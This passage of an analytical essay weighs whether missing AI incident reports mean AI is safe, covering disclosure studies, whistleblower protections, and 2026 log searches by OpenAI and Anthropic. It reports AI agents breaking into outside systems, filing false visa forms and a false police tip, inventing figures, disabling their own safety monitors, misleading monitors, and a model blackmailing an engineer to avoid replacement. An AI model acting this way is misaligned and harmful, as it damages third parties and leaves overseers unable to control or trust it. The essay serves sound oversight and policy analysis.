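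Their search probably missed few disclosures. They read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed and found no new disclosures, which puts an upper limit of about 7% on the share they missed. Both studies leave out companies that had no listed shares at the time, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and this is a larger gap. Anthropic's shares were trading by late November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, so later studies could include it.

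All the incidents in both studies were already public, so the results do not measure how much companies know and withhold. They do show that companies' reports to investors can't fill the gaps in databases of news stories. The probability d that these filings specifically report a given incident is only about 0.01 to 0.02. If a company seldom tells investors about failures that anyone can look up, a filing that reports no failures is very weak evidence that the company has had no others.

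### What only the company can count

Some harms never become incidents that an outsider could look up. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the figure that Mengesha and colleagues used. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at about 1.2 million people a week, given roughly 800 million weekly users. Only OpenAI can search the conversations, so no journalist or university could have produced the estimate.

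OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts, and used a detection system to estimate how often those signs appear in users' conversations. It called the estimate an initial analysis that might change significantly. The main difficulty is that conversations with these signs are rare. OpenAI acknowledged that its system can't find a useful share of them without also flagging some harmless ones.

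Even a small rate of false alarms can distort such an estimate. Suppose 750 out of a million users discuss suicidal plans in a given week, and the system finds 80% of them, or 600. If it also wrongly flags 0.09% of everyone else, that adds about 900 people, bringing the total to about 1,500, or 0.15% of users, which is twice the true rate. These inputs are invented. OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates, so readers can't tell how far off the real estimate might be, or in which direction.

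The estimate also can't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, or made it better or worse, because there is no comparison group. OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in all societies, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in distress. Some may have been in crisis for months before they mentioned it to a chatbot.

The rate at which ChatGPT responds badly in these conversations would be more useful for judging its safety. OpenAI reported that its changes had cut the rate of responses falling short of its standards by an estimated 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the rate before or after. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many bad responses.

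OpenAI published scores from more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI had chosen difficult cases and said that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. It may have withheld a reliable figure for ordinary use, or it may have trusted only its estimate of how much the error rate had changed.

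In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would add tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety testing of future models. It had already done some research on emotional reliance, but it had released earlier models without making these tests standard.

Regulators can demand some of what companies don't publish. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission asked seven major chatbot developers for detailed information about their testing, monitoring and safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*. Such a demand can uncover unpublished studies, but it can't produce results if no study was done.

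### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three quotations comes from the AI debate and which come from old campaigns against regulation. In one, a cancer doctor testifying to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965 opposes any action without "reasonably positive evidence". Another comes from a 2024 letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047. The quotations are similar, but this proves little, because someone who honestly believes that the evidence for a risk is weak will use much the same words as someone who is paid to say so.

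The cigarette companies' own documents made the case against them conclusive. Leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s released millions of internal pages showing that companies had privately accepted dangers they denied in public. In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the major companies had deceived the public for decades. The documents settled what the companies knew at the time and whether their public statements contradicted it, two questions that are still open for AI companies.

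No collection of documents about a frontier AI developer comparable to the tobacco papers has become public. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the tobacco papers took decades to come out and ChatGPT is four years old. Cigarette companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has endorsed calls to slow AI development for the sake of safety. A company that openly warns about its technology may still hide particular failures.

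Employee testimony is the closest thing to such proof. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, cited more than two dozen sources who believed that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. According to IBTimes UK's account of the report, some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, the models had reportedly become difficult or impossible to control.

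If these accounts are accurate, the two companies have serious safety findings that the public has not seen in full. Neither company disputed the accounts in the replies that IBTimes UK relayed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". But anonymous accounts are much weaker evidence than documents, since readers can't check who ran the tests or how often the behaviour occurred. The accounts also concern what models did in tests, so they do not show that either company has concealed harm to customers.

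### Whistleblowers and their protection

Employees can reveal withheld findings only if they can bear the consequences. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million of vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

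The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve illegal conduct. If an employee learns that her company is about to release a model that failed an internal safety test, she may have no violation to report, because there may be no law requiring the model to pass.

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over contact with outside evaluators. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not identify the information or the outside organization that allegedly received it, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

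The three dispute this and say they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says he was told the company had lost trust in him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

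Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and co-wrote both of these articles, treats the dismissals as evidence that companies can't police themselves, and adds that OpenAI disclosed some agent incidents only after outsiders found them. The public facts don't show whether OpenAI punished the researchers for candour or enforced a reasonable rule. Either way, the dismissals could deter others. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an embedded evaluator now have a good reason to say less, and these evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them.

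Legal protection for AI whistleblowers is still incomplete. California's SB 53 protects some of them, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

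The provision on specific dangers would partly address the complaint in the 2024 letter, because a whistleblower could rely on it even if the company had broken no law. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

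### Unflattering results in system cards

The best evidence against the charge that AI companies generally conceal what they find is their own system cards, the reports they publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. In May 2025, although no law required it, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that in a fictional test scenario the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. OpenAI also published its finding that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, and Koch then used that finding to criticize the company.

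Developers sometimes publish bad news without a legal duty to do so. Both of these results are examples, and so is OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations, which led to alarming headlines that the company could have avoided by not publishing it. California has since required large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so newer system cards are only partly voluntary.

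AI companies may have selfish reasons to publish alarming test results. A frightening result can advertise how capable a model is, and a company that reports its own failures may win the trust of customers and regulators. The information is useful whatever the motive. Selective reporting is a bigger problem, because readers see only the tests that the company chose to run and report. They cannot tell from a system card with ten alarming results whether the company left out an eleventh.

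People who know both what a company found and what it published could help check for omissions. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, including the system card for Astra, resigned in autumn 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and need to change their culture. Robinson was in a good position to judge and his criticism is serious, but a careless company can still report its test results honestly.

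The companies that publish such reports also give their critics the most material. Judging developers by the number of failures they had disclosed would rank Anthropic and OpenAI below xAI and Midjourney, which had published nothing about their models' risks when Wan and colleagues graded them in 2025. This would penalize companies for looking for failures and reporting them, and give them another reason to stop.

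## What later searches found in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched months of stored logs for similar events. These searches test the monitoring argument. The companies should have found unreported incidents if the public record was thin because few people had looked, but little new if it already contained most serious incidents.

The test is imperfect because each company chose which logs to search and what to publish. But nearly everything the companies found had happened before they started looking, so neither the searches nor the publicity can have caused it.

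### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July it found that its agents had obtained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved and said so publicly on 21 July.

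OpenAI might well have discovered the agents' behaviour without Hugging Face's announcement, since the alert concerned OpenAI's own computers. But it took records from both companies to establish that they were investigating the same event.

Some people at OpenAI had seen earlier signs of the behaviour, but those who could have stopped it did not have all the information. In late May an internal team observed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage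 did not realize that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. OpenAI let researchers from two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Most public information about May and June comes from OpenAI.

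### What the old logs contained

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Within a day, the company had found three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of real organizations during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.

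The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out one set of transcripts involving internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported on 9 September that this wider search had found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic found more cases when it looked for less serious behaviour. On 9 October it reported several in which models had acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy did not load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In all, Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications,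 none of which the department processed.

Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of the pages had a form for witnesses. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

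OpenAI's review found that on 18 June an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent opened both public and non-public files. Australian authorities said it had not accessed anyone's personal data, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reported that OpenAI notified the Australian government by emailing a public mailbox.

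The time from event to publication ranged from a few days to more than seven months:

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to the victim | Publication | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | 10 September | By late September | OpenAI |
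| Three organizations breached by Claude models | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Fourth breach by a Claude model | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| 20 US visa applications | Disputed | Not published | 8 October | By 10 October | Anthropic |

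News reports give different dates for the visa applications the models filed. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on a US opinion site, cites a State Department official who dated the 19 to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. Most of the forms sat in a government system for about fourteen months before the public heard of them if the official is right, or about two months if the Greek report is right.

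Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed the intrusion on its own. The two organizations Anthropic was able to reach in July had detected nothing.

In two cases, security systems had caught the action but had not identified an AI company's test as the source. One of Anthropic's models published malicious software on a public registry, and the registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. The Philadelphia police website marked the false tip as spam. Both events left records, but someone searching them for AI incidents would have found none. Similarly, the pensioner's bank records a fraud without knowing that the caller's voice was synthetic.

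### Findings that waited for publication

A company can also discover an incident promptly and take months to disclose it. On 16 September, OpenAI published six cases of unexpected model behaviour. It had discovered some of them on 25 May and the most recent on 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one of the May cases, disclosed 114 days after OpenAI discovered it, a user asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. The model used somebody's exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures and made some up.

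OpenAI has since set itself deadlines of six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure and twelve for cases that need a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve other organizations. The deadlines may therefore not apply to a repeat of the Medicare breach, in which OpenAI waited 30 days after discovery to notify the government.

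Some delay is reasonable, because a company that raises the alarm too early may name the wrong victim or cause. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to be told immediately. But he acknowledged that OpenAI should have been much faster in the Australian case.

Disclosure has become quicker since then. On 20 October OpenAI reported that two agents had disabled or weakened its safety monitoring on 3 and 6 October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

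### How thorough the searches were

OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data, or 50 million gigabytes. No team of people could read that much, so AI systems flag material for humans to examine. OpenAI expects the work to take months and has already notified dozens of outside organizations. Some of its agents used exposed passwords to enter online services, and others bypassed paywalls or reached parts of websites meant for internal use.

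In its wider search, Anthropic first scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts.

An agent's explanations can mislead AI reviewers. When Anthropic tested some new monitors on its known incidents, they missed the one that worried the company most. The agent in that case had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. METR had the same problem when it analysed the Hugging Face attack using AI models similar to those involved. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the models' analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express.

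Anthropic's second search found all four incidents that the company already knew about, which is a rough check on its thoroughness. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a search that misses many incidents. Such a search would also have about a 6% chance of missing four other incidents, but it could not plausibly have missed a hundred without finding any.

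This calculation assumes that the search misses each incident independently. The first search overlooked a whole set of transcripts at once, so its misses were not independent. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like, which may have made them easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

Outsiders found some activity that OpenAI had not announced. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Reuters drew on six independent investigators to report that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites, including a chemistry teacher's, to leave messages for one another. The agents had not hacked the sites, and the effect was closer to spam. OpenAI said it was reviewing the most severe cases first and had found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face incident in severity or scale. Both findings can be true, because a review that starts with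 the most severe cases would reach spam last.

### The Manifold ledger

Manifold Security, which sells AI security, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October it listed 59, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The incidents range from agents escaping their test environments to supply chain compromises, in which tampering with one piece of software can affect everyone who installs it.

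Manifold has a commercial interest in making agents look dangerous and their operators unprepared, but its median is consistent with what companies and victims have reported first-hand. In the five cases above with undisputed dates, the delay ranged from 10 days for OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face to more than seven months for Anthropic's fourth incident, with a median of about three months. These are among the best-known cases, so their delays may not closely match the ledger's average.

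The measured delay before disclosure can depend heavily on the starting date. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach 10 days after it began, but 56 days after agents first gained unauthorized internet access on 26 May. Either figure could be justified in a ledger.

The median of 70 days is probably too low for another reason, which is that it leaves out incidents companies have not yet published. Suppose 100 incidents happen on 1 September, and companies publish 40 of them after 20 days and the other 60 after 200 days. At the end of October, a ledger would contain only the first 40, with a median delay of 20 days. The median for all 100 is 200 days. Incidents from the summer of 2026 that companies discover in 2027 will raise Manifold's median in the same way.

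The disclosures gave a full account of the root cause for only 24% of the incidents, and the exact model and version for only 12%. Without those details, an outside researcher can rarely tell whether two incidents had the same cause.

### What the earlier silence was worth

In June 2026 nobody had publicly reported that a Claude model had broken into a real company. This lack of reports was not evidence that no break-in had happened, because Anthropic had not yet found the incidents and at least two of the victims had noticed nothing. The public record would have looked the same whether or not the break-ins had happened, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

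Several serious incidents had occurred without entering the record, so the monitoring argument was right about them. Its fourth step is only that this *could* happen.

These cases don't provide a sound estimate of the general detection probability, d. Nearly all the incidents found by searching old logs will be ones that people missed the first time, however good detection was. An incident that a company caught and published within a week would not be among them. The cases show only that d was below 1.

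The Indian Express notes that Meta has also reported agents going astray on a smaller scale. But the discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic do not show whether developers who have published no search have similar incidents in their logs.

### The sceptics' reading

A sceptic could still find these results comforting, because many of the incidents arose in testing. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened during hacking exercises, with the safeguards used in its public products switched off. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI reported that, in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, the normal ChatGPT setup could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These are the companies' own measurements, but safeguards built to stop hacking would plausibly stop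 some of it.

The victims, however, were not part of any test. Some incidents also affected customers directly. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 of ChatGPT users' images online, according to a Reuters report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*.

The sceptic has a stronger case about the size of the damage. No visa officer processed a false application, and no detective followed the false tip. Anthropic said that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact", as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The Hugging Face breach was more serious, since agents copied private code and obtained credentials for working systems, but nobody has reported a death or injury from any of these events. Anthropic also warned that the same behaviour could do far more damage in stronger models,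 according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. That is a reason to worry about later systems, but it doesn't add to the harm recorded so far.

Companies also disclosed incidents themselves, often with embarrassing details. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from developers, breached companies, independent researchers and government testers. Existing reporting duties did not reveal them, and the Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold.

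Outside factors also contributed to this candour. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and it found the fourth incident while preparing material for METR. When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders also can't tell whether a company that reports nothing has had no incidents. US Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, said he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented, "but I can't know for sure", because reporting was voluntary.

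Two companies searched an enormous amount of data and found no catastrophe, which is the sceptic's best argument. The searches add little evidence about catastrophes, because people would have noticed one without reading any logs. They are more informative about break-ins as serious as the one at Hugging Face, which can go unnoticed. Neither company has found another of that severity, which is evidence that such events were rare in the logs they examined. It is weaker evidence about ordinary customers' agents, because Anthropic lists logs largely from tests and training and does not mention customers' sessions.

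### Why there is no overall rate

Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This is not a reliable estimate of how often such incidents happen, because the fourth incident came from outside that set, and many of the runs probably gave the model a task it could complete without leaving the test.

The rate was much higher when Anthropic recreated the conditions of one incident, using a task that could not be solved within the rules. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models in roughly 30%. Customers' tasks, instructions and safeguards differ from those in both sets of runs, so neither 80% nor one in 23,500 is the chance that a customer's agent will break into something.

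The number of incidents is just as uncertain. Manifold lists 59, while Asianet Newsable, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands. Many of those under investigation come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Hoefer explains that US government guidance counts a "control incident" when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Manifold counts harmful actions that have become public. The two definitions would produce very different totals from the same logs.

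Some incidents may also appear more than once. OpenAI names an affected organization only if the organization agrees, and otherwise publishes only a general account. If an unnamed company later describes its own breach, outsiders may not be able to tell whether that breach is already on the list.

The 50 petabytes in OpenAI's review cannot be used as the denominator either, because they measure how much data the company stored. One agent working for a day can produce more data than thousands of short conversations.

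## Whether the argument makes risk claims unfalsifiable

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI searched their old logs and found serious incidents that nobody had recorded, as supporters of the monitoring argument would have expected. A sceptic can object that if the companies had found nothing, supporters might have kept their view and replied that the companies had searched badly or that the AI systems had hidden the evidence. If supporters would have kept their view whatever the logs contained, they can't cite the logs as evidence for it.

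### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge at length against a different argument about AI risk. They founded an AI company, Mechanize, and begin by noting that critics tell them their work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer, as Casado did.

Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't predict which preferences an AI will acquire in training. They say an AI built with anything like today's methods would end up with alien preferences and, once it was more powerful than people, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

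Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions not only about superintelligence but also about the AI systems that exist before it. They call a theory of how AI learns "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligent systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence.

Critics also think that experience with present systems counts against the theory. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it until it behaved that way and many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly.

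Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. Suppose a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain this, including generosity and a plan to poison everybody. But without specific evidence that she wants to kill her colleagues, the poisoning hypothesis is implausible. They think the hypothesis that today's AI systems are hiding murderous plans is implausible for the same reason.

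Barnett and colleagues' last complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or predict that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, yet have consistently described new evidence as compatible with what they had always believed. They may have reinterpreted their old claims, or the claims may always have been vague enough to fit anything. In either case, the theory explains events only after they happen.

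The cookie example mixes two objections, that a hypothesis is unlikely and that it is unfalsifiable. The poisoning hypothesis is very unlikely, but it is easy to falsify, because a laboratory can test a cookie. People dismiss it because they have long experience of coworkers who brought food and poisoned nobody. They have no such experience of AI systems more capable than themselves. And if a trainer had corrected the coworker every time she seemed ungenerous, her colleagues would learn less about her character from the cookies.

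Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that if training would make an AI friendly whatever its motives, its friendliness is weak evidence that those motives are good. But the weakness of this evidence is no reason to believe the motives are bad, as Barnett and colleagues correctly argue.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that some arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. A valid deduction doesn't need an experiment to confirm it, but it only establishes its conclusion if its premises are true. How training shapes an AI's goals is an empirical question, and researchers can study it in existing systems.

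### The same charge against the monitoring argument

The monitoring argument makes no claim about what AI systems want. A coding agent can delete a customer database by mistake, and the deletion can go unrecorded whether or not the agent has motives. Barnett and colleagues do not discuss missing incident reports in their essay, but a sceptic can easily adapt their charge to this argument.

In the adapted version, supporters treat every recorded incident as evidence that AI is dangerous and blame every lack of incidents on poor monitoring, so no record could count against their view. Similarly, an employee who suspects the coworker's cookies might be told that nobody has fallen ill, and answer that the company keeps no record of stomach upsets. He may be right about the records, but he could say the same in almost any office, and missing records are not evidence that the coworker poisoned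 anyone.

This is a serious objection to anyone who claims that AI is already causing many grave incidents and explains the lack of reports by poor monitoring without offering other evidence. It does not apply to the monitoring argument by itself, which is only the claim that the lack of reports is weak evidence that such incidents are rare. A sceptic could refute that claim by showing that most incidents are recorded.

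The monitoring argument also applies to Barnett and colleagues' evidence that people "rarely, if ever" catch AI systems plotting. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely people would be to catch such plotting if it occurred. Everyday use shows what a chatbot openly says to its users, but reveals little about what an agent does when no one is watching. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026, after the essay appeared, show that a lack of complaints from millions of users is compatible with serious misbehaviour elsewhere, though the break-ins are not evidence of a plan to kill everyone.

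### Popper and auxiliary assumptions

The idea of falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who set it out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in 1934. To distinguish science from other kinds of belief, he argued that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could in principle contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity met this requirement because it predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers who measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919 could have found a different amount.

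Popper's contrasting example was the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. A follower of Adler could say that a man who pushed a child into the water to drown it needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and that a man who gave his life trying to save the child needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper concluded that a theory able to explain both men so easily had not predicted what either would do. He held that observations can't test unfalsifiable claims, but not that such claims are always false or meaningless.

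Some honest claims fail Popper's test because of their form. One documented case would refute the claim that no AI agent has ever broken into a hospital's computers. One case would also prove the opposite claim, that an agent has done so somewhere without anyone noticing, but no search could refute it, because there is always another hospital to check. Popper recognized this difference. A supporter of the monitoring argument can make her claim testable by naming a place and a period. If she claims that agents broke into at least one of 50 named hospitals last year, an investigator with good enough logs can prove her wrong.

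A more general difficulty is that scientists never test a theory by itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general. To predict an observation from a theory, a scientist needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that her telescope works. If the prediction fails, either the theory or one of the assumptions may be wrong.

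Nineteenth-century astronomers ran into this problem twice. Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravity seemed to require. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of all the large planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846, astronomers at an observatory in Berlin looked there and found Neptune.

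Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, and Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, which astronomers called Vulcan. They searched for decades and never confirmed that it existed. In 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity, so this time the error was in Newton's theory.

Both proposals were legitimate, although one was false, because astronomers could test each by looking in a particular place. After the searches for Vulcan failed, it would have been ad hoc to say that no telescope could see it. An ad hoc assumption protects a theory from one awkward result and has no other consequences that anyone could check. Popper held that scientists should add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes their whole set of beliefs easier to test.

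The claim that monitoring is poor is also an auxiliary assumption. It reconciles the belief that AI causes many incidents with the small number on record. It satisfies Popper's rule because people can check it without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Shaffer Shane and colleagues did so when they collected 698 apparent incidents from public posts and found only a small fraction of them in the AI Incident Database.

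Investigators can also use the assumption to decide where to look. If nobody has been reading the logs, a search of old logs should turn up unrecorded incidents. Casper and colleagues described the gaps in the evidence in 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old logs. Anthropic's first search could have found nothing, but it found three break-ins. Its much larger second search found no others as severe as the four the company already knew of, which is evidence against any prediction that its logs contained hundreds of such incidents.

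Supporters can still misuse the assumption, for example to explain the lack of mass-casualty attacks, which people would notice however poor AI monitoring was. The claim that serious incidents *could* go unrecorded is also so cautious that almost no search would contradict it. A supporter could make a more testable claim by predicting that large AI developers publicly report fewer than half of their agents' break-ins within a year. An auditor with access to the developers' logs could refute that prediction.

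Sceptics also rely on an auxiliary assumption. To conclude that AI is safe because few harms have been recorded, they have to assume that monitoring catches most harm. If supporters must provide evidence for their assumption, sceptics must do the same.

### Whether rival theories share the problem

In online forums on AI risk, some of Yudkowsky's defenders have answered the charge another way, arguing that falsifiability is a relation between two theories, so nobody can call a theory unfalsifiable without naming its rival. In one of their examples, a dog is in a burning room. A pessimist predicts that the fire will spread and kill the dog, a doubter predicts that the fire will go out, and an optimist predicts that it will spread but the dog will somehow survive. When the room gets hotter, the doubter turns out to be wrong, but the pessimist and the optimist both expected the heat, so it isn't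 evidence for one over the other. If the optimist calls the pessimist's prediction unfalsifiable, the pessimist can say the same about his.

On this view, the prediction of an AI catastrophe could be tested against the view that powerful AI was not coming, and the evidence so far has favored the prediction of catastrophe. No evidence yet distinguishes that prediction from the view that powerful AI is coming and will turn out fine. Defenders of this argument conclude that optimists cannot fairly call the prediction of catastrophe unfalsifiable without saying the same of their own.

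Critics reply that in the usual sense of "unfalsifiable", which is close to Popper's, a theory can be unfalsifiable even if it has no rival. A forecast that it may or may not rain tomorrow can't be wrong, whatever other forecasters say, whereas a forecast of rain or of no rain can be. The critics add that a person who is nearly certain of a disaster should be able to predict something that happens on the way to it. For example, an astronomer who announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually tell other astronomers where to point their telescopes next week.

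The defenders answer that the end of a process is sometimes easier to predict than its course. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is one half multiplied by itself 60 times, or about one in a billion billion. Physicists can make this prediction because they have measured the decay of enormous numbers of atoms, but there are no similar measurements of superintelligent AI.

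Another exchange is about people who say that recent events have made them more confident of catastrophe. If some events can raise someone's confidence, other events would have had to lower it, by the proof that Sober and Strevens discussed. That person can't then defend the theory by saying it makes no predictions about the present.

Much of this dispute is about the word "unfalsifiable", which people use for two reasonable questions. The usual one is whether any observation could count against a theory. The comparative one is whether the available evidence favours one theory over another, which the likelihood ratio measures.

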